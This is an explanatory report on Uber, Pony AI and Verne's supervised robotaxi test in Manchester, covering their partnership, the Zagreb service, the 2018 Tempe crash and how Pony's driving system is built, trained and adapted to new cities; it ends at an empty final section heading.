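# Uber's robotaxi test in Manchester with Pony and Verne

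## What began in Manchester in October 2026

In October 2026 three companies began testing self-driving cars on the streets of Manchester, in north-west England, as part of plans for a robotaxi service. Uber, the American ride-hailing company, would bring customers through its app. Pony AI (Pony), a Chinese company founded in 2016, supplies the driving technology. Verne, a Croatian company, contributes its experience of running robotaxis as an everyday service. For now a trained person sits behind each steering wheel, and the public cannot ride in the cars.

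News of the test broke on 14 October. Browning (2026) reported in *Uber and Pony AI take robotaxis to Manchester* that the cars were mapping the city's streets and that the companies had not said when a service might open. Most of the public detail comes from Pony. The company wrote online that Greater Manchester's residents and visitors make nearly 6 million journeys a day and that "the region presents an exciting opportunity for robotaxis". On 15 October, Pony posted the news on WeChat, the Chinese messaging platform. Sia (2026) drew on that post in *Pony.ai launches Gen-7 Robotaxi testing in Manchester* and identified the cars as Pony's seventh generation, which already carries passengers in China and in Zagreb, Croatia.

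Manchester appeals to Pony partly because of its layout. According to Sia, it has several centres, many short trips, and close links between the inner city and its suburbs. Mid-sized cities across Europe have much the same layout, so testing in Manchester should prepare Pony for them better than testing in London. Pony and Uber want to put more than 2,000 cars into Zagreb and four other European cities. They had not yet named the four in August, according to newmobility.news' *Pony.ai and Uber plan over 2,000 robotaxis in Europe* (2026), but Sia counts London and Manchester towards the plan. In November, Pony AI Inc. (2026) also gave investors a commercial reason for choosing the two British cities in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, saying that fares there are relatively high.

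Verne was already planning to operate in Manchester two years before the test. *RIMAC ROBO-CAB* (Rosamond, 2024) described a plan to open there after 2026, once the Zagreb service was running, with a two-seat electric taxi that Verne had developed itself. By March 2026, the company had agreements with 11 cities in Europe and the Middle East and was treating Britain and Germany as priority markets (The Next Web, 2026). Verne's earlier groundwork may explain the choice of Manchester better than the city's street layout does, though this is a guess.

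Manchester is the first British city outside London where companies have announced tests as part of a plan for a self-driving taxi service, though self-driving buses and shuttles ran outside the capital earlier. Browning points to the Cambridge Connector, which carries passengers on public roads with safety drivers on board. Engineers at the University of Warwick work on another shuttle project, SCALE, and the university's *self driving shuttle trial extended* describes its move to a more complex route. A taxi has to reach whatever address the passenger enters, rather than repeat a route that its engineers chose and can study in detail.

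The companies have not disclosed how many cars are in Manchester or when they hope to carry passengers. Neither Browning nor Sia says which districts the cars are driving in or how much of the driving the software does. The public description would fit either three cars recording road layouts or thirty practising all day. Pony told investors that it had 2,768 robotaxis across its whole business at the end of September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year.

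In its results of 18 November, Pony reported that it had begun road testing in Manchester and was working towards deployment in both Manchester and London. It did not report any road testing in London, although Browning (2026), in *Uber to bring Pony AI's robotaxis to London network alongside Wayve*, had reported on 8 October that Pony expected to start testing there within weeks. Pony therefore seems to have begun road testing in Manchester first, even though it announced London first. As of early December 2026, the November results appear to be the latest company statement on the Manchester test, and they do not include a fleet size or opening date for the city.

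### The terms

A *robotaxi* is a car that is driven by software and carries paying passengers, with or without a person in the driving seat. The Manchester cars do not meet this definition yet because they carry no passengers. Pony and the press still call them robotaxis, but residents cannot order one.

The car's *automated driving system* is the set of sensors, computers and software that steer, brake and accelerate it. A *safety driver* is a trained driver who watches over that system from the normal driving seat, can take over at any moment, and is legally the driver even while the software is steering. STV News' *Uber launches first self-driving taxis in London* describes the same job in Uber's London cars, where the driver oversees each journey and can take the controls or brake.

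A car is *supervised* if it has a safety driver aboard and *driverless* if nobody is in the driving seat. Companies use the more common words, "autonomous" and "self-driving", for both, which causes much of the confusion about how far robotaxis have come in Britain.

*Level 4* comes from a scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, created to classify driving automation from none (Level 0) to complete (Level 5). A Level 4 system needs no human to take over, provided the car stays within set conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to drive when prompted. newmobility.news calls Pony's system "Level 4-certified", but SAE does not test or certify cars against the scale. The level also doesn't show how a company is operating a car on a given day. A system designed for Level 4 can run under a safety driver's supervision for months in a new city, as Pony's is doing in Manchester.

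The "set conditions" are called the *operational design domain*. They include the streets, speeds and weather, and a Level 4 system is meant to drive itself only within them. The domain usually grows as a service matures. In Guangzhou, in southern China, Pony used to run separate service areas in the city centre and the district of Nansha. It has now joined them into a single area of more than 1,000 square kilometres, so passengers can ride from one to the other. Manchester has no published domain so far. Pony's interest in the links between city and suburbs suggests the company will want one that extends well past the centre and includes faster roads as well as crowded ones.

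Under British law, Uber's ordinary cars are *private hire vehicles*, not taxis. A private hire vehicle is a licensed car that the passenger must book in advance, whereas a taxi can pick up someone who hails it in the street. Although it may be called a "robotaxi", a self-driving car ordered through the Uber app would work like private hire for passengers.

### Who does what

The three companies divided the work in March 2026, before they opened their service in Zagreb. Pony provides the driving system, Verne owns and operates the fleet, and Uber connects the service to a large body of riders (Verne, Pony.ai and Uber, 2026, *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*). Verne is also responsible for getting regulators' approval in Europe and coordinates the cars between Uber's app and its own. Uber handles bookings, payments and customer service,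 and said it also intended to invest in Verne.

This arrangement lets each company avoid the part of the business it is least equipped for. Pony does not have to recruit customers in a country where few people know its name, and Uber does not have to build a driving system. Verne charges, cleans and maintains the cars and deals with the authorities. It also has to catch problems such as flat tyres when a fleet has no safety drivers to notice them.

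The arrangement in Manchester is broadly the same, but it is less clear who owns the cars. Browning writes that Verne contributes its "operational framework", and Sia writes that it manages local fleet operations under the partners' model. Verne owns the cars in Zagreb, but neither says that it owns those in Manchester. Another company could own them. Uber owns the cars in its London service with the British company Wayve, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. When Pony and Uber widened their partnership in August 2026, their release, which the news agency AAP carried, allowed for a different local fleet partner in each market.

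In its results, Pony told investors that it is pursuing Zagreb, London and Manchester through what it calls a co-built fleet model, and that deliveries of robotaxis under this model, in China and abroad, have raised its revenue. Pony therefore earns money by delivering cars for fleets it builds up with partners, which suggests that a partner, most likely Verne, will eventually own the Manchester fleet. The model also gives Pony a reason to enter many cities at once, since it does not have to pay for every fleet itself.

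### Four stages, and where four cities stand

A headline about self-driving cars arriving in a city can refer to any of four stages, which differ in who sits in the driving seat and who, if anyone, is paying.

| Stage | In the driving seat | Passengers | Where, in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | Safety driver | None | Manchester |
| Supervised testing | Safety driver | None | Manchester |
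| Supervised paid rides | Safety driver | Paying public | London, Zagreb |
| Driverless paid rides | Nobody | Paying public | Guangzhou |

In mapping, a car's sensors record lanes, kerbs, signs and signals as it travels the streets, producing a detailed map for the software to use later. A human could steer the whole way. In supervised testing, the software drives and the safety driver corrects it. Manchester appears in both rows because the accounts differ slightly. Browning describes cars mapping the streets, while Pony told investors a month later that it had started "road testing". The two activities can overlap, and the change of wording may reflect progress or just a looser choice of words. The companies have published nothing about how well the software handles Manchester's roads.

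Uber is a stage further along in London, where paying passengers have travelled since September in Ford Mustang Mach-Es that run on Wayve's software, with a licensed driver behind the wheel. Those rides show that Uber can sell supervised trips in a British city, but they are not evidence about Pony, which uses a different system.

Zagreb is a closer comparison, because the same three companies run the service there with the same generation of Pony's technology. The paid service opened on 8 April 2026 with safety drivers. By the end of October the cars had covered more than 200,000 kilometres and completed several thousand passenger trips. In September Pony began carrying passengers with nobody in the driving seat. These rides do not fit neatly into the table, because they are driverless but open only to invited guests. Pony's release of 10 September, which Stockwatch (2026) carried, also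 described them as test rides under Croatia's rules for testing autonomous vehicles.

The Zagreb launch also moved quickly. The companies announced their partnership in late March, when road testing there was already under way, and began charging fares about two weeks later. Manchester may take longer, because the companies made their announcement there near the start of preparations rather than near the end, and because a different country's law applies.

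Pony has reached the last stage in Guangzhou, where it sells rides with nobody at the wheel in three car models that carry its seventh-generation system. It also runs paid driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, China's other three "tier-one" cities. The technology that has a safety driver in Manchester therefore already works without one elsewhere.

It is harder to judge how much of that experience carries over to Britain. Pony's record in China is good evidence that its system can handle dense traffic, but cars drive on the right in China and Croatia and on the left in Britain. Road markings, junctions and drivers' habits also differ. Companies ordinarily test with a safety driver to find out which of these differences matter, and the Manchester results will be better evidence on this than more driving in Guangzhou.

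However well the cars drive in Manchester, the companies would need approval to run paid rides without safety drivers. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) describes several layers of approval for driverless pilots in Great Britain, under a scheme that opened to applicants in May. Transport for Greater Manchester, the city region's public transport body, has confirmed that it has received no applications to run driverless taxis, so the companies have yet to take a formal step towards driverless rides in the city. This is consistent with the current test, in which the cars have safety drivers and carry no passengers. The companies have not announced whether they will offer supervised paid rides first, as Uber did in London, or apply directly for driverless ones.

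## How Uber, Pony and Verne came to work together, 2015 to August 2026

Uber tried to build its own self-driving cars until 2020. Since then it has relied on other companies' cars, offering their makers access to its customers in return. It made its agreements with Pony and Verne after this change.

### Uber's own cars

In 2015 Uber opened a research centre in Pittsburgh and hired dozens of robotics researchers from the city's Carnegie Mellon University. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, believed Uber's survival depended on the work. Drivers take a large part of what passengers pay, so a rival with driverless cars could charge much less than Uber and win its customers. By September 2016 some Pittsburgh customers were riding in Uber's test cars, with staff in the front seats.

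That year Uber also bought Otto, a start-up developing self-driving lorries. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, then sued Uber, alleging that one of Otto's founders had taken trade secrets when he left Google. Uber settled in February 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million.

Five weeks later, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car was a modified Volvo with one safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. It was the first known case of a self-driving test car killing a pedestrian.

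The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reported its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to reduce false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

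The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's management for rarely checking how its safety drivers behaved and for doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

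The Manchester test also relies on a safety driver to supervise the software. The Tempe crash is a reason not to assume that having a driver in the car is enough protection. The company has to make sure the driver pays attention, which probably gets harder as the software improves and the driver has less to do.

Uber stopped testing after the crash and restarted in Pittsburgh that December on a much smaller scale. In December 2020 it handed the whole unit to Aurora, another American self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora. It received a large shareholding in return for the unit and the money, though people usually call the deal a sale.

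### Why Uber turned to partners

Uber still faced the danger Kalanick had described, but it no longer had its own driving system. However, a very large number of people already opened its app when they wanted a ride.

That is valuable to a developer of self-driving cars. A robotaxi is expensive and earns money only while carrying someone, and a new company's app begins with few users. Cars on Uber's app can receive bookings from the first day. Uber's human drivers can also take trips that the cars cannot, such as those that end outside the operational design domain or come at the busiest hour, so customers still get a ride and the developer can start with a small fleet. Uber can work with several developers without knowing which will succeed.

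Uber began offering rides in Waymo's cars in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2023, well before it worked with Pony and five years after settling Waymo's lawsuit. Hawkins, in *Uber aims to launch Europe's first robotaxi service*, counted alliances with dozens of developers in the year to March 2026 and saw them as an attempt to persuade investors that Uber could survive the arrival of robotaxis. In February 2026, Uber began selling developers a package of services, including mapping, fleet financing and help with regulators, according to *Pony.ai and Uber plan more than 2,000 robotaxis across five European cities* (Nordqvist, 2026).

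The strategy's weakness is that developers can find customers without Uber. Waymo takes bookings through its own app in several American cities, Pony has an app in China, and Verne has one in Zagreb. A developer with clearly better cars than its rivals could demand a larger share of each fare or leave Uber. Having many suppliers protects Uber against this, as long as several of them are good enough to replace one another. In London, Uber plans to have Pony's and Wayve's cars on the same network. James Peng, Pony's chief executive, told Browning that he welcomed the competition there.

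### Pony

Peng founded Pony in 2016 with Tiancheng Lou, an engineer who had worked with him at Baidu, the Chinese internet company. From the start, they aimed to build a Level 4 system, which they call a "virtual driver", that could work in vehicles built by other companies. Pony began its first robotaxi pilot in Guangzhou in 2018.

For years, though, robotaxis brought in little of Pony's income. *小马智行* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, describes how the company kept going. It started hauling freight with self-driving lorries in 2019 and set up a lorry division the next year. In 2022, when investors were pulling back from the industry, Peng wrote to staff just before a reorganisation that the company's first aim was to stay alive. Pony then tried selling driver-assistance systems to carmakers, but left that business in 2024, partly because the car model it was working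 on did not reach mass production.

In 2022 robotaxis earned Pony about $9 million, or 13% of its revenue. In 2024 they earned about $7 million, less than 10%, while lorries earned $40 million. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, robotaxis earned $17.8 million, about 40% of the total, according to Pony's third-quarter results. That figure includes revenue from cars delivered to partners as well as passengers' fares, so it doesn't directly measure ridership.

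Pony paid for this growth partly by selling shares. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2024 and in Hong Kong a year later, when it raised more than $800 million. It now runs paid driverless services in four Chinese cities and says that each seventh-generation car covers its own costs in two of them, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. 虎嗅网 points out that this calculation leaves out research, head office and the cost of starting in a new city. The company as a whole still made an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter.

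Those losses make it more important for Pony to share the cost of new cities with partners such as Uber and Verne.

### Verne and its two-seat car

Verne came out of the Rimac Group, Mate Rimac's Croatian business known for fast, expensive electric cars. Work on the taxi project began in 2019, and it was called Project 3 Mobility for several years. In June 2024, Rimac presented it as Verne, named after the novelist Jules Verne. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) described a small hatchback with room for two passengers, on the reasoning that most taxi rides carry only one or two people. Customers would order it through an app, and the fleet would be charged, cleaned and serviced at a central base. The company planned to start service in Zagreb in 2026.

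Verne's service opened in Zagreb in 2026 with Arcfox Alpha T5s, ordinary-looking electric cars that Pony developed with the Chinese state-owned manufacturer BAIC, instead of the two-seater. The two-seater, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was still not on public roads in March, according to The Next Web. Rimac had shown 60 prototypes late in 2025, and Hawkins thought it an open question whether Uber's customers would ever ride in them.

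Verne did not explain the change in its launch statements, but its reasons were probably practical. The company had publicly committed to 2026, and Pony's car was ready. The Arcfox also has a normal driving seat, from which a safety driver can watch the road and take over, so Verne could begin with supervised rides and remove the driver later. That is much harder with a car that has no steering wheel or pedals, because it has to be good enough to carry passengers without a conventional safety driver from its first public trip.

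Using Pony's driving system changed Verne's plans less than using Pony's car did, because Verne had never intended to write all of its own driving software. It had chosen Mobileye, an Israeli company, to supply the system for its two-seater, while Verne would develop the vehicle and the app and run the service. With the two-seater delayed, Verne is for now mainly a fleet operator, and it describes itself as building the "operational layer" for other companies' technology. Marko Pejković, its co-founder and chief executive, stressed the deadline when the service opened: "We said we would launch in Zagreb in 2026. Today, we did."

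### The agreements

Uber and Pony first agreed to work together in May 2025. They planned to start in the Middle East, putting Pony's cars on Uber's app with safety drivers aboard, and later expand to other countries.

Uber first announced plans for Europe that November, and they did not include Pony. At Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, Uber (2025) said that it would begin trials in 2026 in London, with Wayve, and in Munich, with the Chinese developer Momenta, and that it expected other European cities to follow. It did not name Zagreb, which later became the first place in Europe where Uber's customers could book a self-driving car.

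The three companies announced their joint plan on 26 March 2026 in *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*. They said they would start in Zagreb and hoped to have thousands of robotaxis over the next few years, potentially in other European cities and beyond. Verne provided the local operation that the first agreement between Uber and Pony had lacked.

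On 14 August Pony and Uber said they planned to deploy more than 2,000 cars in Zagreb and four other cities as the European part of their agreement. China Economic Review's *China's Pony.ai, Uber to jointly roll out 2,000 robotaxis in Europe* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, adds that the wider agreement again included the Middle East and that the companies gave no completion date.

The figure of 2,000 cars is best read as an ambition that the companies have announced together, with the contracts still to come. Nordqvist warns that it does not mean 2,000 approved cars or firm orders from Uber, and notes that the companies had not said who would pay for most of the fleet or bear the early losses. The figure was also larger than the total number of robotaxis Pony had built by late May, which was 1,776. In November, Pony told investors in its results that its overseas "pipeline" of more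 than 4,000 cars, which includes the 2,000 for Europe, was still under negotiation.

London and Manchester are very probably two of the four unnamed cities. The companies said in August that they would name the next locations later in the year, and Pony announced London and Manchester within a week of each other in October. In its November results, Pony presented the work in both cities as part of the 4,000-car pipeline, and the plan with Uber is the European part of that pipeline that Pony has made public. This comes close to confirming that Sia was right to count both. The companies do not appear to have published a list of the four, and the other two remain unknown.

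### The Zagreb service

The service in Zagreb has opened in steps, and the companies have called several of these steps a European first. The dates in their statements are consistent when each is matched to the step that began on it.

| Date in 2026 | What began | Who could ride | In the driving seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Paid rides through Verne's app | The public | Safety driver |
| 19 August | Paid rides through Uber's app | The public | Safety driver |
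| 10 September | Driverless test rides | Invited passengers | Nobody |

The claim to be Europe's first commercial robotaxi service is based on the April launch. "Commercial" here means that the public could book and pay for rides, since other companies were already testing self-driving cars in Europe. Uber dates its own start to August, so an Associated Press report from London, which Newsday (2026) carried in September, said that Uber had launched its first European commercial service the month before. The cars had been carrying paying passengers for more than four months by then, but passengers had to use Verne's app.

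At the start, the service ran daily from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. and covered about 90 square kilometres, including the wider city centre and the airport (Pony AI Inc., 2026, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*). Pony did not state a fare in that release, so it is hard to compare the price with that of an ordinary taxi.

In early May the news agency AFP found that Verne was operating just 10 cars, which only selected users could ride in, as Nordqvist recounts. This seems to conflict with Pony's statement in April that members of the public could book, but Verne may have been admitting people to the app gradually, which would make both accounts true. When the cars joined Uber's app in August, they covered "key areas" of the city, including the centre, according to Reuters' *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe* (2026).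 The companies still did not disclose the fleet's size, as Popa (2026) noted in *Uber launches its first European robotaxi rides in Zagreb*.

Pony and Verne reported in *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb* (2026) that by 10 September the cars had covered more than 200,000 kilometres and completed several thousand customer rides, with an average passenger rating of 4.7 out of 5. Even if "several thousand" meant 9,000, that would be fewer than 60 rides a day across the city. The cars would also have driven about 22 kilometres for every ride, the length of the entire driverless route to the airport. Most city taxi trips are much shorter, so the cars probably drove a good deal without passengers, either on the way to pick-ups or in testing.

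It is also unclear whether the service grew in the autumn, because Pony gave the same totals for the period to the end of October. The figures are so rounded that they are consistent with either steady growth or very little.

The driverless rides run along a 22-kilometre route that connects Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport. According to EVwire, a large display replaces the front passenger seat in the cars. Accounts differ on who can ride. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, wrote that passengers book through the Uber app, which suggests that anyone can ride. Pony and Verne wrote that the rides were for invited passengers, and Pony used the same description in November. The companies' account is safer to rely on, although the invited passengers might well book through Uber.

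As far as the companies have announced, safety drivers remain in the ordinary paid service. Pony and Verne said in September that they would add more driverless routes over the following months and eventually cover the whole service area. Sia (2026), in *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb*, reported the same plan. Neither the companies nor Sia gave a date for selling driverless rides to the public.

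### How far Zagreb is a guide to Manchester

The Zagreb service is the best available evidence on whether Uber, Pony and Verne can run a robotaxi service together in Europe. They have taken bookings through two apps, kept cars running every day for months, and persuaded a national government to let passengers travel with nobody at the wheel. Pony's software also adapted to the city well enough for the company to remove the safety driver on one route within about five months of the first paid ride.

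However, Verne had unusual advantages in Zagreb. It has its headquarters there and had been working towards the launch since 2019. In Manchester it has to find or build a base and win the confidence of officials who have no particular reason to favour a Croatian company.

Croatia's permission for the driverless rides does not transfer either. The only EU-wide route to approving a fully automated car is limited to 1,500 vehicles a year, according to Popa, and Britain is outside the EU in any case. Pony and its partners can show British officials what the cars have done in Zagreb, but they will have to apply for permission again.

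Driving conditions in Zagreb have also been fairly easy. The service opened in April and closed at nine each evening, so most of the rides up to September would have been in daylight, and the published totals stop before winter. Manchester is dark by about four in the afternoon in December, and many people there want a taxi late at night, after the pubs close. Pony has experience of darkness and bad weather in China, but the rides counted in Zagreb add little to it. A single route to the airport is also a much easier test than a service that must reach any address in a city.

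The April and September releases don't include the most useful figure, how often the safety drivers in Zagreb had to take over. Few interventions across the whole service area, especially after dark, would be a much better sign for Manchester than the passenger rating, since people can enjoy a ride without knowing how close the safety driver came to braking.

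## How Pony's car drives and how it is prepared for a new city

The cars in Manchester use the seventh generation of Pony's driving system, which the company unveiled in Shanghai in April 2025. Almost all public information about how it works comes from Pony. The system as a whole has had some outside scrutiny, because officials in China's largest cities look at accident rates and serious interventions before they issue permits for driverless cars. But Pony has not published test results for most of its specific claims, and no outside body appears to have tested them.

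### The car and its sensors

Pony launched the system in three electric cars: the Toyota bZ4X, the Arcfox Alpha T5 and the Aion V, made by the Guangzhou carmaker GAC. Browning and Sia do not say which one is in Manchester. The Arcfox is the most likely, because Verne already runs it in Zagreb. But Toyota sells the bZ4X in Britain with the steering wheel on the right, which would suit a British safety driver.

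The Arcfox has 34 sensors of six kinds, according to the Chinese car-industry news site Gasgoo (2025). Nine are lidars, which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. They are mounted on the roof and sides and map the surroundings in three dimensions, day or night. Fourteen cameras detect what lidar cannot, such as the colour of a traffic light or the wording of a sign. Four radars use radio waves to measure distance and speed. Radar works better than lidar and cameras in rain and fog, but its picture is coarser. The other seven sensors are four microphones, which help detect sirens, two sensors that detect deep water and one set that detects collisions.

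The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025) puts the system's sensing range at 650 metres, even in rain, snow or fog. That range is doubtful in bad weather, because Pony gives a range of only 300 metres for its radars, the sensors that bad weather affects least. The 650-metre figure probably applies in clear air. The difference matters little in a city, where a car travelling at 30 mph needs only about 23 metres to stop on a dry road.

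The sixth generation, which Pony described in *Pony.ai Debuts Its 6th Generation Autonomous Driving System Design* (2022), had fewer sensors.

| | Sixth generation (2022) | Seventh generation (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicles | Toyota Sienna hybrid people carrier | Three electric cars |
| Lidars | 7 | 9 |
| Cameras | 11 | 14 |
| Radars | 5, one of them long-range | 4, all long-range |
| Other sensors | None listed | 7 |
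| Main computer chips | One or more Nvidia Orin | Four Nvidia Orin |

The four chips, made by the American company Nvidia, can together perform 1,016 trillion operations a second, according to ChinaEV Home's *Pony.ai Debuts Seventh-Gen Robotaxi with 1016 TOPS, Cuts Cost 70%* (2025). *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform* (2026) describes Pony's next computer, which uses Nvidia's newer Thor chips, but the seventh-generation cars use the older ones.

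The most important change for Pony was probably to the parts. *PONY AI Inc. Unveils Seventh-Generation Robotaxi Lineup* (2025), the company's release, says the whole driving kit is now "automotive-grade", meaning it meets carmakers' standards for surviving years of heat, cold and vibration. The release also reports a 70% cut in the cost of parts. ChinaEV Home applies that figure to the whole vehicle, but Pony's release seems to apply it only to the driving kit.

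### If a part fails

A car with nobody in the driving seat has to handle faults by itself. Pony therefore duplicates the sensors, the computing, the power supply and the mechanisms that steer and brake. The processors check one another's output, and some programs can move to a different processor after an error. If the main power supply fails, a second one keeps the computer running.

The car also has two fallback modes, which run on separate hardware from the main system. After a less serious fault, it drives to a safe place and stops. If the fault is too serious for that, it stops in its lane, and Pony aims for it to do so without hitting anything.

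Stopping in the lane would be a particular problem in Manchester, where cars on some roads share lanes with trams on Metrolink, the city region's network. A robotaxi that stopped there would block the line until someone moved it, because a tram can't steer round an obstacle.

### One decision, step by step

While the car is moving, the software continually works out where the car is, what is around it, what is likely to happen next and what to do. The scene below is an illustration, with made-up distances, timings and probabilities rather than Pony's figures.

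A car is travelling at 20 mph, or about 9 metres a second, along a wet Manchester street in the evening. A tram coming the other way has stopped, and a woman with an umbrella has just got off on the far side. She walks round the front of the tram towards the car's lane and comes into view when the car is 25 metres from her.

Pony's software estimates where the car is by combining satellite positioning with a detailed stored map and an instrument that measures the car's acceleration and turning. Satellite positioning alone can be several metres out among tall buildings, but the software can place the car accurately within its lane by matching kerbs and buildings against the map. The map can also show which streets trams use.

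Next, the car has to detect the woman. The lidars pick up an upright, moving shape, although the rain scatters some of their light. The cameras record her outline, but the umbrella hides part of it and the wet road reflects the street lights. Radar works well in rain, but she is walking beside a large metal object whose echo may mask hers. The software combines data from all three types of sensor to classify her as a pedestrian. Pony also uses hand-written, common-sense rules to help the software reject impossible readings. One such rule is that a pedestrian rarely moves faster than 10 metres a second.

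The software then predicts several paths for her and gives each a probability. She might keep walking (70%), stop beside the tram when she notices the car (25%) or turn back (5%). At walking pace she would reach the car's lane in about two seconds. If the car kept its speed, it would cover 18 metres in that time and be 7 metres from her.

Pony's software chooses what to do using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide. The woman's choice depends partly on the car's, since she is more likely to keep walking if she sees it slow down. The software looks for the best response to each of her possible paths while allowing for the worst one. The car brakes because failing to slow down could kill her, while slowing down unnecessarily would delay the passengers by only a few seconds.

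Suppose detecting her and deciding to brake take half a second, during which the car travels 4 to 5 metres. Firm braking on the wet road takes about another 10 metres, so the car stops roughly 10 metres short of her. The cycle keeps running as the car slows, so the software can release the brakes if she steps back.

Pony no longer keeps these steps fully separate. It now trains much of the software "end to end", as one system that turns sensor readings into driving, which it says reduces delay and the loss of information between steps. It has kept some features of the older, separate parts, including the written rules.

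Predicting what other road users will do is probably the hardest part of the scene. Pony warns investors that it may not always predict their movements accurately. It also says that its game-theory method makes driving about ten times safer in heavy traffic, but gives no data to check this against. Pony describes its detection as better than a human's in heavy rain and snow, yet it lists bad weather among the problems that self-driving technology still has to overcome. Companies have legal reasons to write cautiously about risks, but the warning is still a good reason not to assume that Pony has solved driving in rain.

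### Training in simulation

Pony trains the software largely in simulation, using PonyWorld, a system it has developed since 2020. In AI research, a *world model* usually predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an action. Pony uses the term more broadly for PonyWorld, which includes a generator that creates traffic scenes and the sensor readings they would produce, a simulator in which the software drives through them, and measures for scoring its driving. The company's release *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* describes PonyWorld as a complete system for reinforcement learning rather than a conventional simulation tool.

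In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for each and gradually comes to favour those that score well. In the tram scene, the simulator could run the woman's crossing thousands of times with different walking speeds, amounts of rain and distances. Braking too late would score badly, and so would braking hard for someone who was clearly waiting. People at Pony judge examples of the software's driving for safety, comfort and efficiency, and the company uses their judgements to train the scoring system.

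The main alternative is to train software to imitate recordings of human drivers. Tiancheng Lou, Pony's chief technology officer, argued in the 2025 release that a Level 4 car has to be safer than a human driver, and that imitation alone can't achieve this. He has a good case, because an imitator tends to pick up people's bad habits, and recordings contain few examples of rare dangers, such as an uncovered manhole or a child running into the road. Engineers can simulate as many of these dangers as they want without putting anyone at risk.

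However, Pony accepts that its driving increasingly depends on how realistically its simulator, PonyWorld, represents traffic. If the simulated pedestrians behave unlike real ones, the car will learn the wrong responses. This matters in Manchester because most of Pony's experience of real traffic comes from China.

Pony estimates that PonyWorld can generate more than 10 billion miles of simulated driving a week. That would be about 250 times the total distance Pony's robotaxis had driven autonomously on real roads by March 2026. The comparison is little evidence of safety, though, because the software would learn less from a billion miles on an easy simulated road than from a few hundred difficult junctions.

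In April 2026 Pony introduced PonyWorld 2.0, which is meant to find weak points in its driving software. *Pony AI announces PonyWorld 2.0 world model* (Payne, 2026) describes a feature that reviews the software's decisions, identifies situations where it needs more training and creates data-collection tasks for human teams. In Manchester, such a task might be to record more pedestrians around tram stops after dark. Pony has not published a comparison of its cars' driving before and after the upgrade.

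### What remote assistants can do

When a driverless car can't resolve a situation, one of Pony's remote assistants can help. The assistants watch several cars at once on a bank of screens. If a road is closed or badly congested, they can suggest another route or tell the car to pull over.

The people who guide Pony's cars remotely can't steer, accelerate or brake. The software on board decides how to carry out their guidance. This differs from remote driving, in which a person controls a distant car over a mobile network. Pony argues that its approach gives hackers fewer opportunities, because an intruder can take over less of a system that accepts less outside control.

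It also means that nobody outside the car can correct an immediate mistake in time. In the tram scene, the woman would reach the car's lane in two seconds, too soon for a remote assistant to notice her on a screen, understand the situation and send advice. Remote assistance helps when a car is stuck or its software can't handle a situation. Until Pony removes them, the safety drivers in Manchester are the only people who can step in when the software makes a dangerous error.

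The arrangement also depends on only a few cars needing help at a time. If police closed several roads after a big football match, many cars could need guidance at once. Public descriptions of Pony's system don't show how long those cars would wait.

### Preparing for a new city

Preparation begins with mapping. The cars usually record each street more than once. Engineers combine the recordings, remove moving objects such as other cars, and mark lane edges, stop lines, speed limits, and which traffic light controls which lane. The finished map is far more detailed than the one in a phone.

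Next comes supervised testing, with a safety driver who can take control from the software. Each time the driver takes over, the car records what its sensors detected, what the software planned and what the driver did instead. Engineers can then simulate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, because some takeovers prevent a crash and others are unnecessary.

The engineers then correct the map or retrain the software, test the new version and send the cars out again. Pony's tools pick out unusual events from each day's driving and add them to its training and simulation. The company also checks new versions for loss of performance, since a change that improves the car's behaviour at roundabouts could make it worse at crossings. The engineers repeat this cycle until takeovers are rare enough for the company and the authorities to consider the next stage.

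Takeover counts are useful but easy to misread. A cautious safety driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a car meets fewer difficult situations in a quiet suburb than in the city centre. The counts are most informative when they cover the same streets at the same times of day over several months, and when the company separates serious takeovers from minor ones.

Pony says it can typically adapt its system to a new city in less than two weeks, down from six months. No outside body appears to have checked this, and the company does not define exactly when the two weeks begin and end. The claim may cover only the engineering needed to get the software driving competently. Showing that the software is safe in rare situations and getting permission to carry passengers both take much longer.

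### What is different about Manchester

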